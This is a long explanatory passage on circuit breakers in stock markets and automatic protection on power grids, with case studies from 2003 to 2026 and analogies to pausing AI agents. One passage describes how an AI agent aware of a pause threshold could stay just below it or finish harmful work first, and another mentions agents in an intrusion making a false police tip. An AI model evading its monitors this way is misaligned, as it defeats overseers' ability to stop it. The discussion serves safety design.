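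The price band moves with the market. Its reference price changes when the new five-minute average differs from it by at least 1%, but no more than once every 30 seconds. During a steady fall, that average lags the price by about two and a half minutes, so a share has to fall by roughly 2% a minute to reach the lower limit of a 5% band. The E-mini's fall averaged under 0.4% a minute, and a share falling steadily at that rate would not have triggered a pause. Price bands therefore stop sudden gaps but leave long declines to the market-wide halts.

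Narrower bands would catch more of these falls but interrupt more normal trading. They might also speed up a fall if traders sell early to avoid being stuck in a halt, a risk known as the magnet effect. According to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the committee that runs the system reviewed its performance and saw no need to change the daytime percentages.

### Overnight trading

These bands apply only during the regular session, from 9:30 to 16:00. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of the NYSE, plan to begin overnight trading late on Sunday 6 December 2026. This will extend their trading to 23 hours a day, according to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026). ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that the change is mostly for investors overseas.

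The SEC has approved separate price bands for the new overnight session, in an order due for official publication on 10 August. The SEC (2026) noted that it had received no comments on the proposal. The bands apply from 21:00 to 4:00, and each share's listing exchange calculates them, according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026) gives the width as 20%, so with a reference price of $60, Procter & Gamble could trade between $48 and $72.

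A wide price band makes sense at night because companies often publish results outside regular hours, and a share may have good reason to move 15%. With few trades, a five-minute average may also depend on one or two orders. *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), a paper from MEMX, another US exchange, suggested that a moving reference price might help only a handful of the more heavily traded shares. For those shares, an auction after a pause could set the new price.

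A 20% limit would still allow a serious crash. S&P 500 futures can move only 7% overnight, so they could hit their limit while the shares in the index kept trading. Uneven halts like this were part of the problem in 2010. The exchanges treat the present rules as temporary. According to the LULD Plan, they will collect data on overnight trading in the first phase and then propose new protections in a further amendment.

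### What a halt needs in order to work

An exchange can automate a halt because every trade produces a price, which a computer can immediately compare with a threshold. The exchange does not need to know why the price is falling. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation of the flash crash, but the five-second pause did not require one. An AI laboratory has no single number like this. It can count an agent's internet connections or the passwords it reads, but a high count may be normal for the agent's job, and a damaging action such as the false police tip in Philadelphia may barely change the count.

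A halt also requires an operator who can stop all the relevant activity. In 2010, CME could halt E-mini trading because all of it ran through CME's system, but the NYSE could slow trading only on its own exchange. Shared rules have since let the exchange that lists a stock halt trading in it on every US venue. During the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source by ending its evaluation, while Hugging Face could only cut off its own servers. No operator controlled the 75,000 machines infected by Slammer.

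The threshold needs an accepted starting point. Traders who disagree about what a share is worth can still accept yesterday's close or a five-minute average as the price from which to measure a fall. The average may be out of date after real news, which is why a pause ends with an auction to set a new price. For an AI agent that should have no internet access, the starting point is zero connections. It is much harder to agree on the normal behaviour of an agent that browses the web all day.

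Finally, a halt works only if the harm does not continue while the system is stopped. A five-minute pause in trading Procter & Gamble's shares does not close its factories, and most investors can sell afterwards, although one who needs cash immediately may suffer. Stopping an AI agent prevents its further actions, but it does not cancel passwords the agent has already stolen or stop a copy running on someone else's computer. Responders would have to deal with those while the original was paused.

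## How trading halts can make a fall worse

Traders who sell early to avoid being stuck in a halt can push the price down to the threshold that triggers it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled this magnet effect in 1994, and researchers still disagree about how often it occurs.

### Why investors repay their loans before a halt

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) derive the effect without assuming that anybody panics or lacks information. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) set out the model step by step in an earlier draft with the same title.

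Two investors trade a stock that pays a single dividend at the end of the day. Both see news about the dividend as it arrives, but one is more optimistic about it. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more stock. This is safe while the market is open, because the optimist can adjust the size of the holding at any moment. The price S lies between the two investors' valuations:

1/S = w/A + (1 − w)/B

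Here A is the price the stock would have if everyone were as optimistic as the first investor, B is the price if everyone were as pessimistic as the second, and w is the optimist's share of their combined wealth.

The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to (1 − α)S0, where S0 is the opening price and α is the permitted fall, 5% in the main example. After that, a borrower can no longer adjust the holding, and a large enough fall would wipe the borrower out. Neither investor will accept any chance of losing everything, so the optimist repays the whole loan before the market closes. The pessimist then has to put all of the repaid money into the stock, and will do so only at the pessimist's own valuation. At the halt, therefore,

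S = min(A, B) = B

however little the pessimist owns.

Suppose the pessimist values the stock at 1.5% less than the optimist does and owns a fifth of the wealth. Without a halt, the price would be about 0.3% below the optimist's valuation, but at a halt it has to be 1.5% below.

The price makes up this difference as it approaches the threshold, so each piece of bad news moves it further. In the draft's example, the expected dividend has a daily volatility of 3%, and without a halt rule the stock's volatility never rises much above that. With the rule, volatility at the threshold reaches 6% when a quarter of the day has passed, so a 1% fall in the expected dividend takes about 2% off the price. When only a quarter of the day is left, volatility at the threshold is lower, at 4.5%, because a halt would be shorter.

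For a price near the threshold and a short period h, such as 10 or 30 minutes, the main result is

P(price reaches (1 − α)S0 within h, with the rule) > P(price reaches (1 − α)S0 within h, without it)

The halt rule makes the price more likely to fall to the level that triggers the halt. The difference between the probabilities with and without the rule grows as the price approaches the threshold, then shrinks to zero at the threshold, where both equal one. A regulator who chooses a threshold using data from before the rule existed will therefore underestimate how often the market will halt.

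The result depends on how much a borrower could lose while the market is closed. The draft also tests a version in which the dividend can move only a limited amount in a day, so the optimist can keep part of the loan. In that version, halts still lower the price and raise volatility if the optimist starts with 30% or 60% of the wealth, but they raise the price and lower volatility if the optimist starts with 90%, the share used in the main example. The model therefore explains how a magnet effect could arise, but is a poor guide to its size in a real market.

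A halt harms investors who need to sell to reduce their risk, but protects those who trade on mistaken beliefs from losing more money. In the 2024 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues find that overall welfare can rise or fall depending on which motive matters more. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some market falls to bank runs. Stopping such a run can help everybody, unless many of the sellers urgently need cash.

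### Does this happen in real markets?

Market-wide halts are too rare to provide much data, so Chen and colleagues studied how the market behaves as it approaches one. They used trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market neared the threshold for a halt, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading volume grew and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the model, but a market near a 7% threshold has already fallen a long way, and large falls usually make markets volatile even without a halt rule.

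Comparing shares with and without limits is more informative. US regulators introduced limits on individual shares in stages after the 2010 crash, so the economists Brogaard and Roshak could do this. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study from the EU's markets regulator, reports that they found no magnet effect. Extreme price movements became rarer and milder under the limits. Well-informed traders held back some of their trades near the limit because a pause would have stopped them from using what they knew.

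Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two major European venues. Trading slowed down near the threshold, and falling prices even began to recover before the interruption. If traders had been rushing to get out, trading should have become faster and more aggressive. The pattern was the same whether or not the venue had published its thresholds, so secrecy does not explain it. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) also reports a calming effect, in this case from daily limits on individual shares.

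Other studies do find a magnet effect, for example in Taiwan and South Korea. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes the results as mixed. Exchanges use different rules, and many early studies relied on daily prices, which cannot show what traders did in the minutes before a halt.

The length of the halt may explain part of the disagreement. In Chen and colleagues' model, investors sell early because a halt would prevent them from trading for the rest of the day. A European trader facing a pause of a few minutes has much less reason to sell early. If so, the magnet effect should be strongest where a halt can close the whole market until the next day, as it could in China in January 2016.

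### China's four-day rule

The CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell by 45% between June and August 2015. China's securities regulator responded with a rule for market-wide trading halts, which took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the index, up or down, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later.

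| Beijing time | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%; 15-minute halt | 13:12 | 9:42 |
| Trading resumed | 13:27 | 9:57 |
| Index down 7%; market closed for the day | 13:33 | 9:58 |
| Trading time between the halts | About 6 minutes | About 1 minute |

On 7 January, investors could trade for only about 13 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days in which the market had lost more than 10% of its value. The index rose 2% the next day.

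The small gap between the thresholds was a serious flaw. After the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day, and they had 15 minutes to prepare their sell orders. Something similar happened in New York on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for 30 minutes after the Dow Jones index fell 350 points. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 550 points and the market closed for the day. US exchanges then replaced the point thresholds with much wider percentage ones.

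In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index approached a threshold, the futures were no more likely to fall from one moment to the next, and their ordinary volatility did not rise, but sudden price jumps became more likely. More traders wanted to trade immediately, but the supply of orders for them to trade against did not grow. In a period without the rule, when the index moved far enough to have triggered a halt, jumps did not depend on the distance to the threshold. These results are the best evidence of a magnet effect in a market-wide halt, although they come from only two crashes.

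Jian and colleagues also argue that there was no major economic news in those four days. This is doubtful, because China's central bank set a weaker official rate for the yuan on 7 January, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire the next day. The halts probably sped up a fall that had other causes. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) find in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

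### New York, 24 August 2015

Halting a single security can cause a different problem when traders need its price to value another security. An exchange-traded fund normally costs about as much as the shares it holds, because dealers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They need to know both prices to do this.

On the morning of Monday 24 August 2015, the New York Stock Exchange's safeguards against a crash delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares that funds held, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Many funds were already trading, but dealers could not tell what they were worth or offset the risk of buying them, and their prices plunged. The price bands that the exchanges had adopted after the 2010 crash then paused trading 1,278 times. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 funds and similar products, an average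 of more than three each.

Prices also swung wildly in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, although all the shares listed on Nasdaq had opened on time, so the unopened shares were not the only cause. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, studied 926 funds for the SEC. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds that lost the most standing orders were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the fewest. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund followed the S&P 500. The quarter of funds that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least closely. Investors who wanted to get out of the US market quickly probably sold these funds first.

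The bands also made it easier for prices to fall than to recover. They were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading, when 78% of the affected funds had their first pause. For the most heavily traded funds, a band was 10% wide before 9:45 and 5% afterwards. If a fund's price moves by one full band before each pause, three steps of 10% take it from $100 to about $73, but it then needs seven steps of 5% to get back to $100. With a five-minute pause at each step, the recovery takes more than half an hour even if everybody agrees that the fund is worth $100. Limits on the price at which a fund could reopen slowed recovery further.

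### The four halts of March 2020

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the US market-wide halt had stopped trading on only one day, in October 1997. The pandemic then triggered it four times in ten days, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen 7% from the previous close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) documents these four halts.

| Date, 2020 | Halt began (New York time) | Reopening began | S&P 500 at the close |
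|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 9:49:13 | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9:50:44 | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 9:45:01 | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 13:11:17 | Down 5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Price quotes became steadier after each reopening, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt ending. The group recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute pause. It also saw no need to prevent halts just after the opening, even though most of the index's shares had not completed their opening auctions when the halt of 16 March began.

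The exchanges were reviewing their own rules, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, and had no similar market without halts for comparison. Extreme volatility often subsides by itself. Hui Chen, an economist who helped develop the magnet-effect model, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

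The evidence on early selling is also divided. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry group, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which contradicts the magnet effect, according to Jamaica Observer's *The World Federation of Exchanges finds circuit breakers effective*. The index also never fell the 13% needed to trigger a second halt, whereas China's index did reach its second threshold, which was only two points beyond the first. The index came closest to 13% on 16 March, but its final slide that day began about 35 minutes before the close, when the 13% halt no longer applied.

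Two later falls were smaller. The S&P 500 lost about 6% on 4 April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs. That was less than the 7% fall needed to trigger a market-wide halt, but China's 5% threshold would have stopped trading that day. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web. A halt that day is very unlikely, because halts depend on the S&P 500, and technology shares, which led the fall, make up less of that index than of the Nasdaq.

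### When linked markets keep trading

In March 2020, the exchanges' computers stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, but CME's staff had to halt the related futures by hand. They did so when they heard the halt announced on a conference call with the other exchanges, about a minute after the index crossed the 7% threshold. In the meantime, traders bought and sold about 4,400 futures and options contracts on CME. Options exchanges also cancelled about 5,000 trades that took place after the halts began. The delay was short because the New York Stock Exchange had opened the call before the index crossed the threshold, so the participants were already on the line.

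A longer gap could be more harmful if sellers who cannot trade on one exchange move to another. European evidence suggests that they mostly wait. Guillaumie and colleagues studied 8,896 halts on EU venues in 2016, including halts in shares that also traded elsewhere. When the main exchange paused a share, trading in it dropped sharply on the smaller exchanges that stayed open, because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a new price. The researchers call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. *Coordination of Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, Gomber and Panz, 2017) examines 2,337 interruptions on Deutsche Börse, the main German exchange, and concludes that exchanges do not need to coordinate their halts formally because traders' behaviour already does so.

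A trading halt works only if traders are free to wait. On 10 October 2025, when President Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff and prices fell steeply, many cryptocurrency traders could not wait. These traders often borrow most of the money for a position. If the position loses too much, the exchange's software sells it automatically, which can push the price down and force more sales. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of these forced sales, known as liquidations, in 24 hours. They affected about 1.6 million traders.

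Crypto exchanges have no shared halt, and that day their prices also differed. USDe, a token meant to stay close to one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but traded much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued its customers' collateral at its own price, so it liquidated some customers whose collateral would have been sufficient on another exchange. It later paid about $283 million in compensation. Some exchanges also closed customers' winning positions to cover other customers' losses. A trader who had balanced a bet on one exchange with an opposite bet on another could be left with only the losing bet.

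If Binance alone had paused trading, it could have stopped its own forced sales, but its customers could not have adjusted their positions while prices moved elsewhere. A joint pause would have avoided this, but nobody had the power to order one. In other automated systems, too, halting one part is fairly safe if the connected parts can wait for it to return, but risky if they have to keep acting on its last reading.

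### Choosing the threshold, the pause and the reopening

Chen recommends basing the threshold on how much a market normally moves, which would have made it wider in China than in the United States. But *Managing excess volatility*, a study of German and Spanish shares, finds that interruptions work better with tighter price ranges and shorter pauses. The two recommendations are compatible if a threshold is judged together with the pause it triggers. Traders have little reason to rush to sell before a pause of a few minutes, so an exchange can trigger one often. A threshold that closes the market for the day needs to be far from both normal movements and the threshold before it.

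Only about half of the European venues that Guillaumie and colleagues examined disclose the threshold that triggers a halt. Clapham's results suggest that keeping it secret, which might seem to prevent early selling, makes little difference to short pauses. Secrecy could matter more for an automatic limit on AI agents. An agent that knew how many connections would trigger a pause could stay just below that number, or finish the harmful part of its task before reaching it. Slammer could do neither, because it had no way of anticipating a block.

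The right length for a pause depends on what is causing the fall. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market in which a burst of mistaken orders sets off automatic sales. A halt limits the fall because the burst runs out while nobody can trade. When lasting bad news, such as a pandemic, has made shares less valuable, a 15-minute halt mostly delays the new price, although it may give buyers time to work out what that price should be. Chen therefore proposes that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading as well as a large fall. Such signs are harder to measure than a price, and checking them by hand would bring back some of the delay that an automatic halt removes.

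Exchanges have coordinated better since March 2020. On three of the four halt days, S&P 500 futures had already hit their 5% overnight limit, so their price could not show how far investors expected shares to fall. CME widened this limit to 7% in October 2020. It also began reopening the futures ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before shares can reopen, so that share traders have a recent price to work from.

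Exchanges need to design reopenings as carefully as halts. European exchanges usually restart trading in a share with an auction that ends at a random moment, which makes it harder to manipulate the price with a last-second order. They extend the auction if the likely price is too far from the normal range. After the March 2020 halts, most single-share pauses occurred because prices were rising too fast as the market rebounded. A reopening rule that lets prices move only in small steps would have held these shares below their value, as it did with the funds in August 2015.

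## Automatic protection on power grids

A power grid cannot pause for five minutes as a stock exchange can, because it stores very little energy and has to match supply to demand at every moment. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators start to slow down immediately, and within seconds they may be too slow to run safely. Engineers therefore leave the response in the first seconds to automatic protection systems.

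### How quickly a grid slows down

Grids carry alternating current, which goes through 50 cycles per second in Europe (50 hertz, or Hz) and 60 in North America. The generators in conventional power stations spin in step with this frequency. If demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the motion of these heavy machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Their resistance to this change is the grid's inertia. In the first moments after a loss,

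df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2HS)

Here df/dt is the rate of change of frequency, in hertz per second, and f0 is the normal frequency. ΔP is supply minus demand, so it is negative after a power station fails. S is the total capacity of the spinning generators. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds their stored energy could replace their full output. The 2 appears because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy.

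Suppose a 50 Hz grid with H = 4 seconds loses supply equal to 5% of its capacity. For a grid with 40,000 MW of generators, this is 2,000 MW, or about two large power stations. Then

df/dt = 50 × (−0.05) / (2 × 4) = −0.31 Hz per second

If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in about three seconds, too soon for anyone to read an alarm, choose a remedy and carry it out. With half the inertia, it would take about 1.6 seconds. Solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and add little inertia unless their owners equip them to imitate it. In practice, the frequency soon falls more slowly because other generators raise their output and motors draw less power as they slow down.

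### The layers of protection

| Layer | Typical speed | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Under 0.1 seconds for a nearby fault | Disconnect a line or generator |
| Automatic load shedding | Under a second once triggered | Disconnects blocks of customers |
| Reserves | About a second to several minutes | Raise supply or lower demand |
| Human operators | Minutes | Redirect power, switch equipment, reconnect customers |

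A protective relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when they suggest a fault, such as a short circuit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the most common type for transmission lines, which divides voltage by current:

Z = V / I

A short circuit lowers the voltage V and raises the current I, so the apparent impedance Z = V/I drops. The relay checks for this drop over three stretches of line, called zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and trips after a brief delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line, as a backup in case other equipment fails, and trips after one to two seconds. The relay cannot distinguish a distant short circuit from heavy demand when both lower Z by the same amount. In either case, if the voltage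 sags to 80% of normal and the current doubles, Z falls to 40% of its usual value.

Automatic load shedding cuts off blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls below a set level. Some grids also use a voltage threshold. Engineers choose the blocks in advance, so nobody has to decide during the emergency which neighbourhoods will lose power.

Reserves include power stations running below full output, batteries, and large customers who have agreed to use less power. Load shedding works faster once triggered, but the quickest reserves usually act first because the threshold for load shedding is set low enough to make it a last resort.

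Relays and similar devices mostly protect the equipment they are attached to. Suppose three identical lines each carry 70% of their limit. If one trips, the other two must carry 105% each. If another trips, the last must carry 210%. Each trip protects one line from damage but makes the next trip more likely. A cascade can spread this way without any relay malfunctioning.

### North America, 14 August 2003

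The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in the United States and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days. The times below come from the task force that the U.S. and Canadian governments set up to investigate.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15:05 | The first of a series of major lines failed in north-east Ohio |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line tripped on overload, with no fault |
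| 16:08:59 and 16:09:06 | Two more major lines tripped, cutting northern Ohio off from the south and west of the state |
| 16:10:38.6 | The last major line from Cleveland to the east tripped; power flowing from Ontario into Michigan surged from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW |
| 16:10:39 to 16:10:50 | Load shedding around Cleveland cut 1,750 MW of demand, which was too little to stop the fall in frequency |
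| 16:13 | The cascade was over; 508 generating units had disconnected |

The early failures happened because the local power company, FirstEnergy, had let trees grow too close to its lines, and the lines touched them. Sammis-Star tripped because it was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage, so its zone 3 relay measured the low impedance that a distant short circuit would have produced. Over the next five minutes, 13 other important lines tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays that engineers had set to reach just as far. These were false trips in the sense that the lines had no fault, although every relay operated as set.

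The Task Force concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded and accelerated it. If the relays had not tripped the overloaded lines, those lines might have held for 20 to 30 minutes before they heated up and sagged into something. One smaller line did carry 160 to 180% of its normal load for 20 minutes. Operators could have used the extra time to disconnect some customers in Ohio and keep power on for the rest. North-east Ohio also lacked automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage. Investigators' modelling suggests that such a system might have acted by 16:09:06 and reduced or removed the later overloads.

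More time might not have helped the operators. They had an hour between the first line failure and the loss of the Sammis-Star line, but FirstEnergy's computers were failing for most of it and the staff did not grasp how bad the situation was. An extra half-hour would have helped only if somebody had recognised the danger and been ready to cut power to customers.

Automatic protection also limited the damage. Relays separated the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid, which stayed mostly unaffected. Within the separated area, most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces had enough generation to meet their demand and kept their power. The relays protected lines and generators from severe damage, so most of the equipment was available for the recovery.

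The Task Force's main recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties, and Congress did so in 2005. NERC, the body that writes North America's grid standards, also limited how sensitive relays on major lines may be. Under its usual test, a relay must not trip a line carrying up to 150% of its highest seasonal rating. This gives operators more time during an overload but still lets the relay respond to a short circuit.

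### Britain, 9 August 2019

Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 16:52 on a Friday. Relays cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second. Lightning strikes are common and normally cause no power cut, but this one set off three losses of supply.

| Source | Power lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 MW | Its control system became unstable after the voltage dip |
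| Little Barford gas power station | 641 MW, in three stages | Its steam turbine tripped, and its two gas turbines followed |
| Small local generators | About 500 MW | Their own protection disconnected them |

The megawatt figures come from the grid operator's technical report, as summarised in TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*, and add up to nearly 1,900 MW. According to Edwards (2019), in *Comment On National Grid Blackout Investigation*, the operator was holding 1,000 MW of reserves for immediate use, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected.

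At first the reserves stopped the fall at about 49.1 Hz. Then one of Little Barford's gas turbines tripped, and about 76 seconds after the lightning the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, the threshold for load shedding. Relays cut off about 5% of demand, and the frequency returned to normal within five minutes of the lightning. More than a million customers lost power, for up to nearly an hour according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), but the other 95% of demand stayed connected, which makes this the clearest success for load shedding among the three blackouts.

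The small generators show how local protection can spread a disturbance. Each had a device to disconnect it if its neighbourhood became separated from the main grid, because a generator that kept running there could endanger repair crews. Some of these devices treated a rapid change in frequency as a sign of separation, and many had a limit of only 0.125 Hz per second. In the worked example above, the frequency falls more than twice as fast, so a device with that limit is likely to disconnect its generator while the whole grid is short of power.

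Dozens of electric trains around London also shut down unnecessarily when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, although their power supply had not failed. Many needed a technician to restart them, so passengers were stuck long after the frequency had recovered.

National Grid ESO, the grid operator, said in its *Publication of final technical report* that the system had "operated as it should". That fairly describes the load shedding but not the generators. Ofgem, the energy regulator, found that the two power stations should have stayed connected, and Utility Week reports that their owners agreed to pay £4.5 million each. A programme later paid the owners of small generators to raise the limit on their devices to 1 Hz per second. Without the 500 MW lost from small generators, the shortfall would have been about 1,380 MW, still more than the reserves were meant to cover.

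### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with high voltage, and the frequency fell only later. This sequence of events comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by investigators appointed by Europe's association of grid operators, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which covers the panel's 472-page report. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the power flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and generators and other equipment can absorb it.

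| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power flows oscillated twice; operators steadied them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage began to climb as large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz |
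| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnected across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe; their frequency dropped and load shedding began |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France tripped |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected, and the system collapsed |

Within 22 seconds of the first large trip, the Spanish and Portuguese grids fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Each generator that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage for the others and made them more likely to trip. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. Spain's transmission grid was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. the next day.

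Some generators tripped at voltages that the rules required them to withstand, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The transformer near Granada tripped when the main 400 kV grid was at only 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The usual European range is 380 to 420 kV, but Spain allowed its grid to reach 435 kV at times, and generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Even a plant that followed the rules could therefore have little or no margin.

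The load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It was designed for a shortage of supply, which lowers the frequency. Disconnecting customers corrects a shortage, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The formula at the start of this section describes only one way a grid can fail. The panel found that even much more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe.

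Spain's operators switched shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some of them during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use. Events then moved too fast for the operators to decide to reconnect the rest and do it. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

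As in 2003, the trips that isolated the failing area protected everyone outside it. A small part of south-west France briefly lost power, but the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

The panel recommends that grid operators automate the shunt reactors, keep Spain's voltage within the usual European range, check generators' protection settings and design load shedding that can cope with fast changes in voltage. It also wants renewable plants to adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage. According to EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, Spain had for many years required these plants to have this capability but had not used it, and planned to start in late 2025. UKERC, a British energy research centre, notes that the Spanish operator had already identified the problem and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. The recommendations are voluntary,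 and the panel's mandate does not include monitoring whether anyone follows them.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Customers can also destabilise a grid by disconnecting all at once. At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a transmission line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. NERC's *Incident Review* found that data centres drawing about 1,500 MW then switched to their own backup power, although the grid's equipment had not disconnected any of them.

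Two sensible automatic rules combined to cause this disconnection. Most line faults are temporary, so the grid's equipment tries to reconnect a tripped line several times. This fault was permanent, and the attempts produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Many data centres can switch to batteries during one such dip and then return to the grid. But some count the dips, and typically move to backup power after three within a minute and stay there until a person reconnects them. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected together and stayed off the grid for hours.

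The loss of demand raised the frequency to 60.047 Hz and the local voltage to 7% above normal. Neither rise was dangerous, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that had been supporting it. NERC warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres. About 1,500 MW of demand disconnected in a similar event in February 2025.

The warning proved right on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled loose from a line in the same area. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, and accompanying slides from the local utility, Dominion, give preliminary timings:

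| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line tripped, reconnected and tripped again |
| 07:56:33 | About 2,970 MW of data centres left the grid |
| 07:57:40 | About 1,100 MW more left |
| 07:59:05 and 07:59:55 | Reactors came on to lower the voltage |
| 08:06 | The regional grid had brought supply and demand back within limits |

When the first group of customers disconnected, the voltage rose, and PJM, the regional grid operator, says this caused the second group to disconnect. It was a small cascade of customers disconnecting to protect their own computers. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, the largest such event in its history. Its grid serves a demand of about 100,000 MW and is part of a much larger interconnected system, so the frequency rose by less than 0.1 Hz. Operators had minutes to respond, which was enough time. The same loss would have been far more dangerous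 on a smaller or weaker grid.

A PJM manager said that the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Disconnecting causes their owners little trouble or risk, since batteries and generators keep the computers running. The rest of the grid bears most of the risk, so owners have little reason to change their settings unless somebody requires it. The batteries and generators also mean that cutting the grid supply would not by itself stop an AI system.

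US rules do not yet require data centres to stay connected through grid disturbances. Six days before the July event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for data centres by 31 December 2026, covering connection requirements and the data needed to model their behaviour. A standard for the minimum disturbance that a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting will probably come in 2027, three years after NERC's investigators saw the problem.

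AI companies could create a similar problem if many of them set their models to stop automatically on the same warning signal, such as a newly discovered software flaw. Each stop could be reasonable, but hospitals and banks that relied on one model and kept another as a backup could lose both.

### Why engineers can test this protection

Grid engineers have equations that predict how lines and generators will behave. To study the 2003 blackout, investigators simulated the eastern grid in steps of a quarter of a cycle, or 240 steps per second. The results closely matched recorded flows and voltages until 16:10:40, about four seconds after the fastest part of the cascade began. The model let investigators ask what would have happened with different relay settings or more load shedding. Even so, the Task Force thought the fastest events might be too complex for anyone to prove every explanation.

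Inspectors can also check protection settings. A relay is set to trip at a particular voltage, current and delay, and the rules give the required values. An engineer can test a relay without endangering the grid by feeding it false readings and timing its response. An inspection before the blackout in Spain could have found many of the wrong settings there.

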